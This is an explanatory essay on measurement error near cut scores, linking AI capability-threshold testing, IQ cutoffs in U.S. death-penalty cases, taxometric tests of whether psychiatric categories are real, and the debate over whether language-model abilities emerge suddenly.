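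Repeated attempts at the same tasks can make a test look more precise than it is. OpenAI's consistency test for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, consisted of 102 attempts at 34 tasks. If all the attempts are independent, the SEM at the model's score of 90% is about 3 points. If the model always gets the same result on a given task, there are only 34 independent observations, and the SEM is about 5 points. The model led its predecessor by three points, which is about the same as the smaller SEM.

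### Several tests and many versions

Developers rarely rely on one test, and the rule for combining tests changes the error rate. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 45% on each of three 40-item tests, each with a cut score of 50%. If luck on one test is independent of luck on the others, the model has a 68% chance of earning the label when passing *any* one test is enough, and a 3% chance when it has to pass *all* three.

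The "all" rule produces the opposite error. A model with a true rate of 55% on each test should get the label, but it passes all three only about half the time. OpenAI's three canary thresholds for "High" in cybersecurity use this rule, which makes sense if an attacker needs all three skills. But one unlucky result can keep a capable model below the threshold, so a narrow miss is weak evidence for ruling out the capability.

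Testing many versions of a model and keeping the highest score, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, works like an "any" rule. If ten versions each have a true rate of 45%, the chance that at least one passes is 98% on the 40-item test and 22% on the 400-item test. These figures assume that the versions' chance errors are independent. Versions of one model that answer the same questions will share much of that error, so the real chances are lower, though still higher than for a single version. Anthropic has a good reason to use the highest score, since it wants to know what the model can do at its best. But the highest of ten scores tends to be too high, so a developer would need a higher cut than for a single score to keep the same rate of false alarms.

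### Two death-penalty cases

American courts have faced these problems in death penalty cases. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that states may not execute people with intellectual disability, but left the states to decide how to apply the rule. Diagnosis requires low intellectual functioning, difficulty with everyday life, and onset during childhood or adolescence. An IQ of about 70 became the usual marker for low intellectual functioning.

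Florida used an IQ score of 70 as a strict cutoff, so its courts would not consider other evidence of disability from a prisoner whose scores were all above 70. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hall v. Florida* (2014) concerned Freddie Lee Hall, who had nine IQ evaluations in 40 years, with scores from 60 to 80. The sentencing court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, which left scores from 71 to 80.

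The justices ruled against Florida by five votes to four. They noted that a score of 71 represents a range of 66 to 76 with 95% confidence, and held that when a score is within the test's margin of error, the defendant must be allowed to present other evidence, such as school records and testimony about daily life. The size of the error supports their ruling, because with an SEM of 2.5 points, a person whose true IQ is exactly 70 will score 71 or higher on about 42% of tests.

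The ruling did not remove the cutoff. Courts now had to consider more evidence for someone who scored 75, but Hall did not challenge states that had a strict cutoff at 75 or above, so scores of 75 and 76 could still lead to different treatment. A mistake at the new cutoff does less harm than one at the old cutoff, because a score of 75 only lets the person present further evidence and does not decide the case.

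*Hall* left open how to combine several scores. That question reached the justices in the case of Joseph Clifton Smith, an Alabama prisoner with scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) includes long opinions on both sides about what to do with such a list. The choice of method moves the result by nine points:

| Way of combining Smith's scores | Result |
|---|---|
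| Highest score | 78 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Median | 74 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.9 | About 73.5 |
| Lowest score | 72 |
| Lowest score minus one SEM | 69 |

The composite is below the average because scoring this low on five tests is rarer than scoring this low on one. The 0.9 is an illustrative assumption. No expert in the case calculated a composite.

Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, argued that any sound method would be acceptable, but that using the lower end of the lowest score's error range was unsound. He gave the example of a pupil who takes twelve yearly tests and scores 90 or above on ten, in the 80s on one and 71 on another. A rule based on the lowest score would ignore eleven results in favor of the outlier. He also argued that higher scores are more trustworthy, because anxiety, lack of sleep and poor effort all reduce a score. That seems partly right, but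 the *Hall* opinion also lists practice from earlier tests and lucky guesses, which can raise a score.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who supported dismissing the case, answered that the experts had weighed Smith's scores with other evidence and that none had used a formula. She cited a professional association's view that when scores cluster far below 100, the true score may be even lower. The association attributed this to regression to the mean, which normally pulls the best estimate back toward 100. A composite of low scores does come out lower than their average, but for a different reason.

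Much of the disagreement is about whether the errors in the five tests are independent. If they are, and each test has an SEM of 3, the SEM of the average is about 1.3. The 95% range around 74.6 is roughly 72 to 77, which excludes 70. If the tests share a flaw, averaging doesn't remove it, and *Hall* had already warned that repeated testing can give consistent scores that are consistently wrong. The same caution applies to an AI developer that treats agreement among five similar question sets as five separate pieces of evidence.

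On May 21, 2026, the justices dismissed the case without deciding how courts should combine scores. Associated Press' *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* (2026) reported that Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined the three liberal justices in the majority. The lower courts' finding that Smith is intellectually disabled stands, so Alabama may not execute him. A month later the justices declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner with four scores, even though experts for both sides had found him ineligible for execution, according to Totenberg's *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* (2026).

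AI developers also have to choose how to combine scores, but they have an advantage over the courts because they can choose before seeing any results. Alito's argument for trusting high scores also applies to models, since poor prompting and refusals lower a model's score. But answers memorized in training raise it, so the highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate.

### Setting an alarm below the line

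Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels, which is another way to deal with error near a cut. As with a score of 75 after *Hall*, reaching an alert threshold prompts further inquiry but doesn't decide the outcome. Stelling and colleagues also argue for safety margins in thresholds, because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly.

The size of the margin depends on the precision of the test. Suppose that a true success rate of 50% marks the dangerous level, and that a developer wants at most a 5% chance of missing a model that has just reached it. On a 40-item test, the alert must be set at 15 correct answers, or 37.5%. On a 400-item test, it can be set at 184, or 46%. The lower threshold on the short test causes many more false alarms. A model with a true rate of 40%, well below the dangerous level, would set off the alert about 69% of the time on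 the 40-item test but less than 1% of the time on the 400-item test.

This margin covers only measurement error, but an alert threshold also has to allow for how much models might improve before the next full assessment. If they typically gain three percentage points on the 400-item test in that time, the alert should be at about 43%.

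## How do psychologists test whether a category is real?

A panel can set a cut score on any test, whether or not the people above and below it differ in kind. Psychologists use a different set of methods to test for a difference in kind, which grew out of a dispute about psychiatric diagnosis.

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, fifth edition (DSM-5), defines disorders as categories with diagnostic criteria. For example, it lists internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study and requires at least five of nine symptoms within a year, so a teenager with four doesn't qualify. Supporters of dimensional systems object that the fifth symptom is only one more step along a scale. One such system, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), describes mental problems as continua from ordinary variation to serious impairment.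 Psychologists often choose between these views on theoretical grounds. As Ruscio and Wang (2022) point out, diagnosing a disorder assumes that people fall into categories, while rating its severity leans toward treating it as a dimension.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl thought that data could show whether a category is real, for each condition separately. In *Bootstraps taxometrics*, Meehl (1995) wrote that classification "is not a matter of convention or preference". He called a real latent category a *taxon*, as opposed to a group that someone makes by cutting a dimension. For example, people with an extra copy of chromosome 21 would be a group even if nobody had named them, while adults over six feet tall are a group only because someone picked six feet. A taxon is a break in structure, and *taxometric analysis* is a family of statistical procedures for detecting one.

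Meehl's main example was schizophrenia. He proposed that about 10% of people carry a genetic liability to it and that many of them never become ill. If he was right, a list of diagnosed patients would leave out much of the taxon, so researchers couldn't start from known members the way a panel does in the contrasting-groups method. His first report on the problem, Meehl (1965), *Detecting Latent Clinical Taxa by Fallible Quantitative Indicators Lacking an Accepted Criterion*, deals with cases where researchers have several imperfect measures, called indicators, but no accepted way to tell who belongs to the taxon.

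Whether a condition is a taxon or a dimension affects how psychologists build tests and look for causes. A good test for a taxon concentrates its questions where they best separate the two groups, while a test for a dimension should cover the whole range. Meehl also argued that a dimension can result from many small influences that add up and interact, whereas a taxon can result from one specific cause or a fork in development. But neither answer determines whether a condition exists or deserves treatment, and Ruscio (2015) notes that a clinic or court can sort people into psychopaths and nonpsychopaths whether psychopathy is a taxon or a dimension.

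### Why two humps are not enough

Plotting everyone's scores and looking for two humps can miss a real taxon. Suppose a sample contains two groups of equal size, and the scores in each follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation. The combined plot has two humps only if the group averages are more than two standard deviations apart. At 1.5, the curves merge into a single broad hump. Small groups are even harder to see. If one group makes up 10% of the sample and averages three standard deviations above the rest, the plot still has only one hump, with a bulge on its right side.

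Scores can also form two humps when there is no taxon. Suppose every item on a long test has average difficulty, and ability follows a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Under the logistic item curve from the first section, two humps appear once the steepness *a* exceeds about 1.41. With *a* = 3, about 64% of people have a success rate below 20% or above 80%, and only about 11% are between 40% and 60%, even though most people's ability is close to the average.

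Psychologists use taxometric procedures to examine how the relationships between indicators change from the low end of the scale to the high end, rather than relying on one set of scores.

### MAMBAC and MAXCOV, step by step

The two classic procedures are easiest to follow with invented data. Suppose a researcher has three indicators of some condition, measured in points. In the first version of the data, the sample contains two equally large groups whose averages differ by two points on every indicator. Within each group, each indicator has a standard deviation of one point, and the indicators are uncorrelated. The second version has one continuous trait that follows a bell curve, with no groups. The indicators have the same overall spread in both versions, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

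MAMBAC, short for "mean above minus below a cut", needs two indicators. The researcher ranks everyone by their score on the first, the *input*, and picks a cut point. The researcher then takes the average score on the second indicator, the *output*, for the people above the cut and subtracts the average for the people below it. Repeating this for cuts all along the ranking gives a curve.

| Share of people above the cut | Difference with two groups | Difference with one dimension |
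|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 | 1.90 |
| 90% | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| 50% | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.38 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.90 |

The difference between the average outputs above and below the cut forms a peak if there are two groups and a bowl if there is one dimension. With two groups, the average on each side depends only on how many members of the higher group are there. A cut in the middle puts 84% of the higher group above it and 16% below. Multiplying that gap of about 68 percentage points by the two-point difference between the groups gives 1.37. A cut near the top leaves only members of the higher group above it, but they also make up nearly half of the people below, so the difference shrinks to about one point. With one dimension, the difference keeps growing as the cut nears the top, because the people above it are fewer and more extreme.

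The peak's position also gives a rough estimate of the taxon's size, because a smaller taxon moves the peak toward the upper end. With three indicators, a researcher can choose input and output in six ways and check whether the six curves agree.

MAXCOV, for "maximum covariance", needs three indicators. The researcher again lines people up by the input, but this time divides the line into slices. Within each slice, the researcher computes the covariance of the other two indicators, which measures how strongly they rise and fall together. If the indicators are unrelated within each group, the covariance in a slice is:

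covariance = p × (1 − p) × D₁ × D₂

Here *p* is the share of people in the slice who belong to the taxon, and D₁ and D₂ are the differences between the group averages on the two output indicators. The covariance is zero when everyone in a slice belongs to the same group, because the two indicators are uncorrelated within a group. It is highest when half the slice belongs to the taxon, since members score high on both indicators and the others score low on both.

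In the two-group data, the covariance is 1.00 in a thin slice at the middle of the line, 0.42 one point further up and 0.07 two points up. In the one-dimensional data, it is 0.50 in every slice. The covariance should therefore peak if there is a taxon and stay flat if there is only a dimension.

Researchers now often replace MAXCOV with MAXEIG, which summarizes the covariances among all the output indicators in one number, the largest eigenvalue, and is interpreted the same way. A third procedure, L-Mode, uses factor analysis to estimate each person's score on whatever the indicators have in common. Researchers then plot those scores and check for two humps, which are easier to see because combining indicators reduces noise. Two groups that are 1.5 standard deviations apart on each of three indicators are about 2.6 apart on the average of the three, which is enough for two humps to appear.

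### Comparing real curves with simulated ones

Real curves are rarely this neat. Small samples make them irregular and skewed scores distort them, so two researchers could interpret the same curve differently. The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) replaces this judgment with a number.

A program first builds two artificial datasets, one with a taxon and one with a dimension. Both copy the real data's sample size, score distributions and correlations, so an oddity such as lopsided scores affects both simulated curves as well as the real one. The program then runs the same procedure on all three and measures how far the real curve is from each simulated one, using the root-mean-square distance (the square root of the average squared gap). The index is:

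CCFI = distance from the dimensional curve / (distance from the dimensional curve + distance from the categorical curve)

If the real curve is 0.08 from the dimensional curve and 0.02 from the categorical one, the CCFI is 0.80, which favors a taxon. If the distances are swapped, the CCFI is 0.20. *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* (Stamovlasis, Vaiopoulou and colleagues, 2025) treats values between 0.4 and 0.6 as ambiguous. It also lists requirements for the data, including at least 300 people, group averages at least 1.25 standard deviations apart on each indicator, and correlations between indicators no higher than 0.30 within each group.

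Their own results show how an index can mislead when indicators measure several things at once. In a survey of Greek secondary school students, confidence in learning languages had an average CCFI of 0.18, which is clearly dimensional. When the researchers pooled questions about three kinds of achievement goals, the procedures gave 0.30, 0.54 and 0.27. The average, 0.37, would count as dimensional, but the researchers called the structure ambiguous because the procedures disagreed.

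Kliem, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested the DSM-5 category for gaming in *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys of German adolescents*, using data on 36,630 ninth-grade students. They calculated the index for every assumed prevalence of the disorder from 2.5% to 97.5%, in steps of 2.5 points. The average was 0.31 for the nine DSM-5 symptoms and 0.18 for the four in the World Health Organization's ICD-11. The result was weaker for girls, at 0.39 on the DSM-5 symptoms, which is close to the ambiguous range. The researchers found no sign of a natural boundary, at five symptoms or anywhere else, and recommended setting the diagnostic threshold by outside criteria such as truancy.

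### Methods that assume an answer

Many studies that claim to have found types of people use other methods, which often can't show whether the types are real because they assume either categories or a continuum from the start.

Cluster analysis sorts people into groups whose members resemble each other. A researcher who asks for three clusters in a list of adult heights will get groups of short, medium and tall people. Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues write in *Categories or dimensions?* (2026) that clustering algorithms "impose (rather than test for) categorical structures". They cite simulations in which these algorithms find too many clusters.

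Latent class analysis also assumes that people belong to classes and that symptoms are unrelated within each class. If two classes leave some correlation unexplained, the researcher can add a third and a fourth. Enough narrow classes will account for a smooth dimension, as a staircase with enough steps approximates a ramp.

Factor analysis instead explains the correlations among indicators by one or more continuous factors. In the invented data above, every pair of indicators has a correlation of 0.5 in both versions, so a factor analysis would find the same single factor whether the indicators reflected two groups or one dimension. A good fit in a factor analysis or a latent class analysis therefore doesn't show whether a trait is continuous or categorical.

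### How often do researchers find a taxon?

*Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2011) reviewed 311 taxometric findings from 177 articles, with a combined 533,377 participants. As published, 38.9% of the findings favored a taxon. That share was much lower in newer and better studies, and in those that used simulated comparison data. After adjusting for these and other study differences, the reviewers estimated the true share at 14%.

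Nine years later, *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) meta-analyzed 317 findings from 183 articles that used a comparison index. Findings that favored a dimension outnumbered those that favored a taxon by five to one, and the findings did not favor taxa overall in any of the 17 subject areas. Mental disorders were no more likely to appear categorical than normal variation in traits such as personality.

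The meta-analysis also compared these findings with 185 others, from 96 articles that had not used the index. Studies that used the index were 4.88 times more likely to favor a dimension, even after controlling for subject area. The meta-analysis concluded that many of the earlier taxa were spurious. That is probably right, though studies that used the index may also have been better in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. The count covers only differences between people, so it doesn't give odds for AI models, which differ from each other for other reasons.

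Six conditions remained plausible taxa because most independently replicated findings supported them: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of aggression), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia. The evidence for problem gambling, for example, is still mixed. Kliem and colleagues cite a British study that found strong support for a taxon, a South African one that found modest support, and a third that found none. Schizotypy, the liability that Meehl had in mind, was among the promising candidates in 2011 but is missing from the 2020 list.

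### How recruitment can create a category

*Artificial admixture* means merging separately recruited groups into one sample, which can make a dimension look like two categories. Researchers are tempted to do this when a condition is rare, because a random sample contains few cases and a clinic can supply more.

Toffalini and colleagues searched for every published taxometric study of autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), learning disorders and several related conditions. They found only 14, which reported 85 analyses. All five studies that tested ADHD as a disorder found it dimensional, and both studies of language impairment favored a dimension. All four studies of autism as a disorder, including one that also tested ADHD, mostly or entirely favored a taxon for autism. The other studies looked for subtypes within a diagnosis, and each reported a taxon in at least some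 analyses.

The results closely followed the sampling:

| Sampling | Analyses | Favored a taxon |
|---|---|---|
| Admixture evident or suspected | 31 | 20 (64.5%) |
| Admixture probably absent | 54 | 8 (14.8%) |

These counts alone can't establish that admixture caused the difference. All the autism studies had some admixture and most of the ADHD studies did not, so the gap could partly reflect a real difference between the two conditions. The analyses also aren't independent, since a single ADHD study without admixture supplied 22 of the 54 analyses in the second row. If all 22 favored a dimension, leaving that study out would change the second row to 8 of 32, or 25%, still much lower than the first.

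The reviewers therefore ran a simulation in which they knew there were no categories. They generated a single continuous trait and three indicators that each shared 77% of their variance with it, and gave a diagnosis to the top 1% of people on the trait. They then simulated a study that combined 1,000 people from the general population, about ten of whom would have the diagnosis, with 1,000 diagnosed people recruited separately.

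Across 1,000 repetitions, the median CCFI was 0.88 and the lowest was 0.80, so every sample strongly indicated a taxon that did not exist. A mixture model, a clustering method that can return either one group or two, also consistently returned two. Both results come from a gap in the sample. Half of the people come from the top 1%, but only about 40 of the 2,000 come from between the 95th and 99th percentiles. A researcher who pooled the newest AI models with much older ones could create the same kind of gap, and there may also be too few comparable models for such an analysis.

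When the simulated team instead drew all 2,000 people from the general population, the median CCFI fell to 0.47 and the mixture model supported one group. But 95% of the CCFI values were between 0.40 and 0.58, nearly all within the ambiguous range. The procedure no longer produced a false taxon, but it rarely identified the dimension.

Toffalini and colleagues think the cause was probably *nuisance covariance*, correlation that remains between indicators within each group. They point out that it may be almost impossible to avoid if the condition is a dimension, because good indicators must track the trait closely and so also correlate with each other among people without the diagnosis. In the simulation, that correlation was about 0.60, twice the recommended limit.

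The reviewers also discuss the opposite error, missing a real taxon because the sample contains too few of its members. This matters most for language impairment. In samples of about 600 children, an impairment rate of 4% to 10% means at most about 60 cases. One of the two studies repeated its analysis with a broader definition that gave about 100 cases and still found a dimension. The risk is smaller for ADHD because researchers also found a dimension in a clinic sample where about 72% of patients had the diagnosis.

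It is still unclear whether autism is a taxon or a continuum. The least biased evidence for a taxon comes from one secondary analysis that included only the unaffected siblings of autistic children. Twin research suggests a continuum, since the genetic influences on ordinary autistic traits largely overlap with those on diagnosed autism. A small share of autistic people carry rare gene variants with large effects, and they could form a distinct group within an otherwise continuous condition. None of the studies tested whether the categorical results came mainly from people with these variants.

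Two studies didn't fit the general pattern. One found that ADHD was dimensional despite admixture, and the other found subtypes of autism without admixture. So admixture doesn't always produce a false taxon, and studies can find taxa without it.

### A real difference below the official line

A category can also reflect a real difference that lies somewhere other than the official cutoff. Intellectual disability usually requires an IQ below about 70, the cutoff the Supreme Court considered in *Hall*. In 1938 the geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed that most people below that cutoff are at the low end of normal variation and severe disability has different causes.

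*Discontinuity in the genetic and environmental causes of the intellectual disability spectrum* (Reichenberg, Cederlöf and colleagues, 2015) tested his idea by studying the siblings of affected people. Sweden and Israel gave cognitive tests to nearly all young men called up for military service, and Israel also tested women. This gave the researchers more than a million pairs of siblings. They counted the lowest 3% of scores as mild disability and used medical records to find siblings of people with severe disability (an IQ of at most 35).

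Siblings share many genes and usually a home, so if severe disability were the far end of the same distribution as mild disability, the siblings of severely disabled people should score even lower than the siblings of mildly disabled people. The tests used a nine-point scale with a midpoint of 5.

| Average score | Sweden | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| All siblings in the comparison population | 5.10 | 5.49 |
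| Siblings of people with mild disability | 3.31 | 3.36 |
| Siblings of people with severe disability | 5.17 | 4.90 |

In Sweden, the siblings of people with mild intellectual disability scored below average by about 44% as much as their brothers did. By the same rule, the sibling of someone with an IQ of 35, which is 65 points below average, would be expected to score about 72. But the siblings of severely disabled Swedes had average scores. Reichenberg and colleagues concluded that severe disability is a distinct condition, possibly caused in part by mutations that neither parent carries.

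The Israeli result is less clear. The researchers described these siblings as indistinguishable from the population, but the siblings' average was 0.59 points lower, which is more than chance would usually produce in a sample of 297. That gap is still less than a third of the one for mild disability. The study also had too few twins to repeat the analysis for severe disability. It compared the two ends of the disabled range, so it can't show at what IQ the causes change.

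A later Swedish study identified 37,787 people with an intellectual disability. *The origins of intellectual disability* (Plomin, 2022), a commentary on that study, reports that only 10% of them had severe or profound disability and describes the other 90% as the low end of the normal distribution. On this evidence, the official cutoff, an IQ of 70, falls within a continuous range, and the difference in causes appears well below it.

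Height has a similar pattern. *Common Variants Show Predicted Polygenic Effects on Height in the Tails* reports that siblings of the tallest 0.25% of people in a health survey were on average 1.29 standard deviations above the mean, but siblings of the shortest 0.25% were only 0.97 below it. Siblings of moderately short people were 1.05 below, so the shortest people's siblings were no shorter than this group. This suggests that some extreme shortness has separate causes.

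Genetic studies make the division between mild and severe intellectual disability look less sharp. *Evidence for the additivity of rare and common variant burden* examined 1,096 patients in northern Finland. Rare damaging variants were more frequent in severe disability but also contributed to mild disability, while common variants that slightly lower cognitive ability contributed equally to both. *Clinical and genetic characterization of intellectual disability* found a single-gene cause in 13% of patients with mild disability and 21% of those with moderate to profound disability. The mix of causes seems to change with severity, so a severe group that differs from the mild group on average can still include people whose disability has the same causes as mild disability.

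This evidence also differs from a peak in a MAMBAC curve because it concerns causes, and people whose abilities have different causes may still be spread evenly along the same scale. Toffalini and colleagues make the reverse point about autism, that shared genetic causes don't by themselves prove that the traits form a dimension.

### Defenses of categories and objections to the tests

Clinicians have a practical reason to keep categories because many decisions are yes or no, such as whether a patient gets a drug or a school provides extra help. Toffalini and colleagues defend practical thresholds for such decisions, even for ADHD, where impairment rises with symptoms without any visible step. But they object to treating the resulting diagnosis as evidence of a natural boundary.

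A more ambitious defense of categories is that dimensional results describe only the indicators researchers used. Behavior ratings may show a smooth range of severity even if some of the people rated form a distinct biological group, as those with rare genetic variants might in autism. This is possible, but the argument can be used to defend almost any category unless its supporters say which measurement would reveal the group. Toffalini and colleagues suggest judging a subtype by whether it predicts how patients develop or respond to treatment better than severity and other known factors do.

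The usual taxometric analysis also compares only two structures, one taxon and one dimension, but a condition could involve three groups, or a taxon whose members differ greatly in severity. The CCFI shows which of the two simulated structures is closer to the data, and both may be wrong. In *Clarifying Boundary Issues in Psychopathology*, Ruscio and Ruscio accept that no single statistical tool can answer every question about structure, and they propose using taxometrics as the foundation of a wider research program.

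The CCFI's reported accuracy depends on suitable data too. Kliem and colleagues cite a large simulation study in which averaging the three procedures, with 0.5 as the dividing line, gave 98% accuracy. The mostly ambiguous results from Toffalini's simulation came from data that broke the rule on nuisance covariance. Only seven of the 14 studies in their review reported enough to check that rule, and only five reported how skewed their indicators were. Extreme skew can make a dimension look like a taxon.

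A random sample may contain too few cases of a rare condition to reveal a taxon, while recruiting extra cases from clinics may create a false one. A large random sample can solve this, but getting 100 cases of a condition that affects 1% of people takes about 10,000 participants, more than fifteen times the median sample of 600 in the analyses that Toffalini and colleagues reviewed.

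## Do AI abilities appear suddenly, or does the scoring make them seem to?

There may be too few comparable AI models for a taxometric study. Researchers have instead looked for breaks by plotting test scores against model size. In 2022, some of these plots seemed to show abilities appearing suddenly.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if larger models have it, smaller models lack it, and extending the smaller models' trend could not have predicted it. The paper plots test scores against training computation, with computation on a logarithmic scale. On eight tests, across five families of models, scores stay close to chance over a range of sizes and then climb well above it.

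On a set of arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Google's LaMDA models did so until they had 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether models understand a word in context. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training method was the cause, but Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the redesign they had suggested.

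The points on these plots are far apart. The two largest PaLM models had 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, so the plot can't show whether the score jumped or climbed gradually over that nearly ninefold increase in size. The size at which an ability appears also varies. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance even though GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice as large did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

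Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring was part of the explanation. If a test gives credit only for a long answer that is exactly right, steady improvement may not show in the score. They checked six tasks and found that as small models grew, they gave the correct answers higher probability even while their scores stayed flat. But they thought scoring was an incomplete explanation because they also saw jumps on tests where the model only had to pick one of a few options.

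### Thirty-two steps in a row

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed this suspicion into a mathematical argument. They begin with a well-established regularity, that a model's *loss* falls smoothly as the model grows. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or a piece of one), averaged over many tokens. For a model with N parameters, they write:

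loss = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative

The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−loss), which rises smoothly toward 1. If an answer has L tokens and the test gives credit only when all of them are right, the score is:

accuracy ≈ (probability of one correct token)^L

Counting the wrong tokens instead gives a score of about L × (1 − probability), which is proportional to the error rate. The accuracy formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this assumption is false, but the formula still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

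The same arithmetic applies to any task that takes many steps, such as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a computer network. The next table is for a hypothetical task of 32 equally difficult, independent steps.

| Success rate per step | Completes all 32 steps | Average steps completed before the first failure | Average steps correct, if each is marked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
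| 80% | 0.08% | 4.0 | 25.6 |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 | 28.8 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 | 30.4 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 | 31.4 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 | 31.7 |

A model that gets 98% of steps right is about fifteen times as likely to complete the whole task as one that gets 90% right. It also completes nearly three times as many steps on average before its first failure, but it gets only 9% more steps right overall.

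The chance of completing the whole task rises steeply, but without a jump. If each new generation of models halves the failure rate per step, starting from 20%, that chance goes from 0.08% to 3%, 19%, 44% and 67%. A developer who tests all five generations will see a climb, while one who tests only the first and last will see what looks like a sudden new ability. A small test can also hide the low early success rate, since the first-generation model has a 92% chance of scoring zero on 100 such tasks.

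The steps in a real task are rarely equally difficult. If a model succeeds 99% of the time on 31 steps of a 32-step task but only 5% of the time on the remaining one, it completes the task about 4% of the time. Once it learns that step as well as the others, it completes the task 72% of the time. Unlike the whole-task score, results for the separate steps can show whether a model learned one missing skill or improved a little at everything.

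### Testing the explanation

Three-digit addition is a striking example of an ability that seems to appear suddenly. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports accuracy of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If each answer consists of four independent digits that must all be right, the success rates per digit would be about 32%, 53% and 95%. The rate per digit would then have improved faster per doubling in size between the two smaller models, where the accuracy curve looks nearly flat, than between the two larger ones.

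Schaeffer and colleagues ran this kind of check on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy rose sharply with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by counting how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct, the improvement looked smooth. When they added more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance.

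But these smooth curves come from only four models, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, was 26 times the size of the next one, so they can't rule out a jump between those two sizes. Berti and colleagues also object to the substitute score. If the correct sum is 9724 and the model answers 2724, only one token is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. They add that the plots with more test problems use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks modest.

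To look beyond arithmetic, Schaeffer and colleagues examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Signs of emergent abilities appeared under at most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods. In a list that Wei had compiled by hand, two methods accounted for more than 92% of the cases: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and no credit otherwise. That share would be weaker evidence that scoring produces the apparent jumps if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two methods anyway.

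The count of five also depends on a cut score. Schaeffer and colleagues divided the gap between a model family's best and worst scores by the typical change in score from one model size to the next and, according to Berti and colleagues, counted an ability as emergent only if this ratio was above 100. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a ratio of 8.5, although most readers would call the last step a jump.

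Schaeffer and colleagues found more direct evidence by rescoring LaMDA on tasks where its multiple-choice grades had jumped. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer.

The researchers also deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One experiment used networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers applied a cut score to each picture, counting only those with an error below a fixed level, the ability to rebuild pictures seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that scoring can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but not that it caused the jumps in language models.

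Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says, more cautiously, that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages and that language models may still have real ones.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists pointed out that the work doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. One reply is that some abilities jump even when the test gives partial credit. Berti and colleagues list modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, and translation from French to English. The translation result is weak evidence because it used BLEU, a score based on matching phrases. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that BLEU can be zero for an answer with no four matching words in a row, so it also exaggerates sudden changes.

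Stronger evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted their scores on 12 tests against loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two exams and two sets of math word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

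The researchers rescored the two exams with the Brier score and with the probability of the correct option, and the turning point remained at about 2.2. They also found a problem with how Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score. Lower Brier scores are better. On a question with four options, a model that always answers "A" with full confidence averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% gets 0.75, though neither knows anything about the question. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 can therefore look like steady progress when the model has only learned to spread its guesses. Du and colleagues argue that, by this standard, only the largest LaMDA model had beaten chance on the rescored tasks.

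The English exam Du and colleagues used was MMLU, which has more than 14,000 questions, so a shortage of test data is unlikely to explain the flat part of that curve. But the 28 smaller training runs all ended with scores near chance on these four tests, so the evidence for a rise after the turning point comes from just three models, which were tested repeatedly during training. Du and colleagues didn't use a smoother score for the two word-problem tests, where a model has to get a chain of steps right, so the product-of-steps argument could still explain those results.

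Scores also climb gradually after the turning point, so the curve bends there rather than jumps. This is a break in trend, plotted against loss instead of time. Other developers can't use a loss of 2.2 to find the turning point in their own models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

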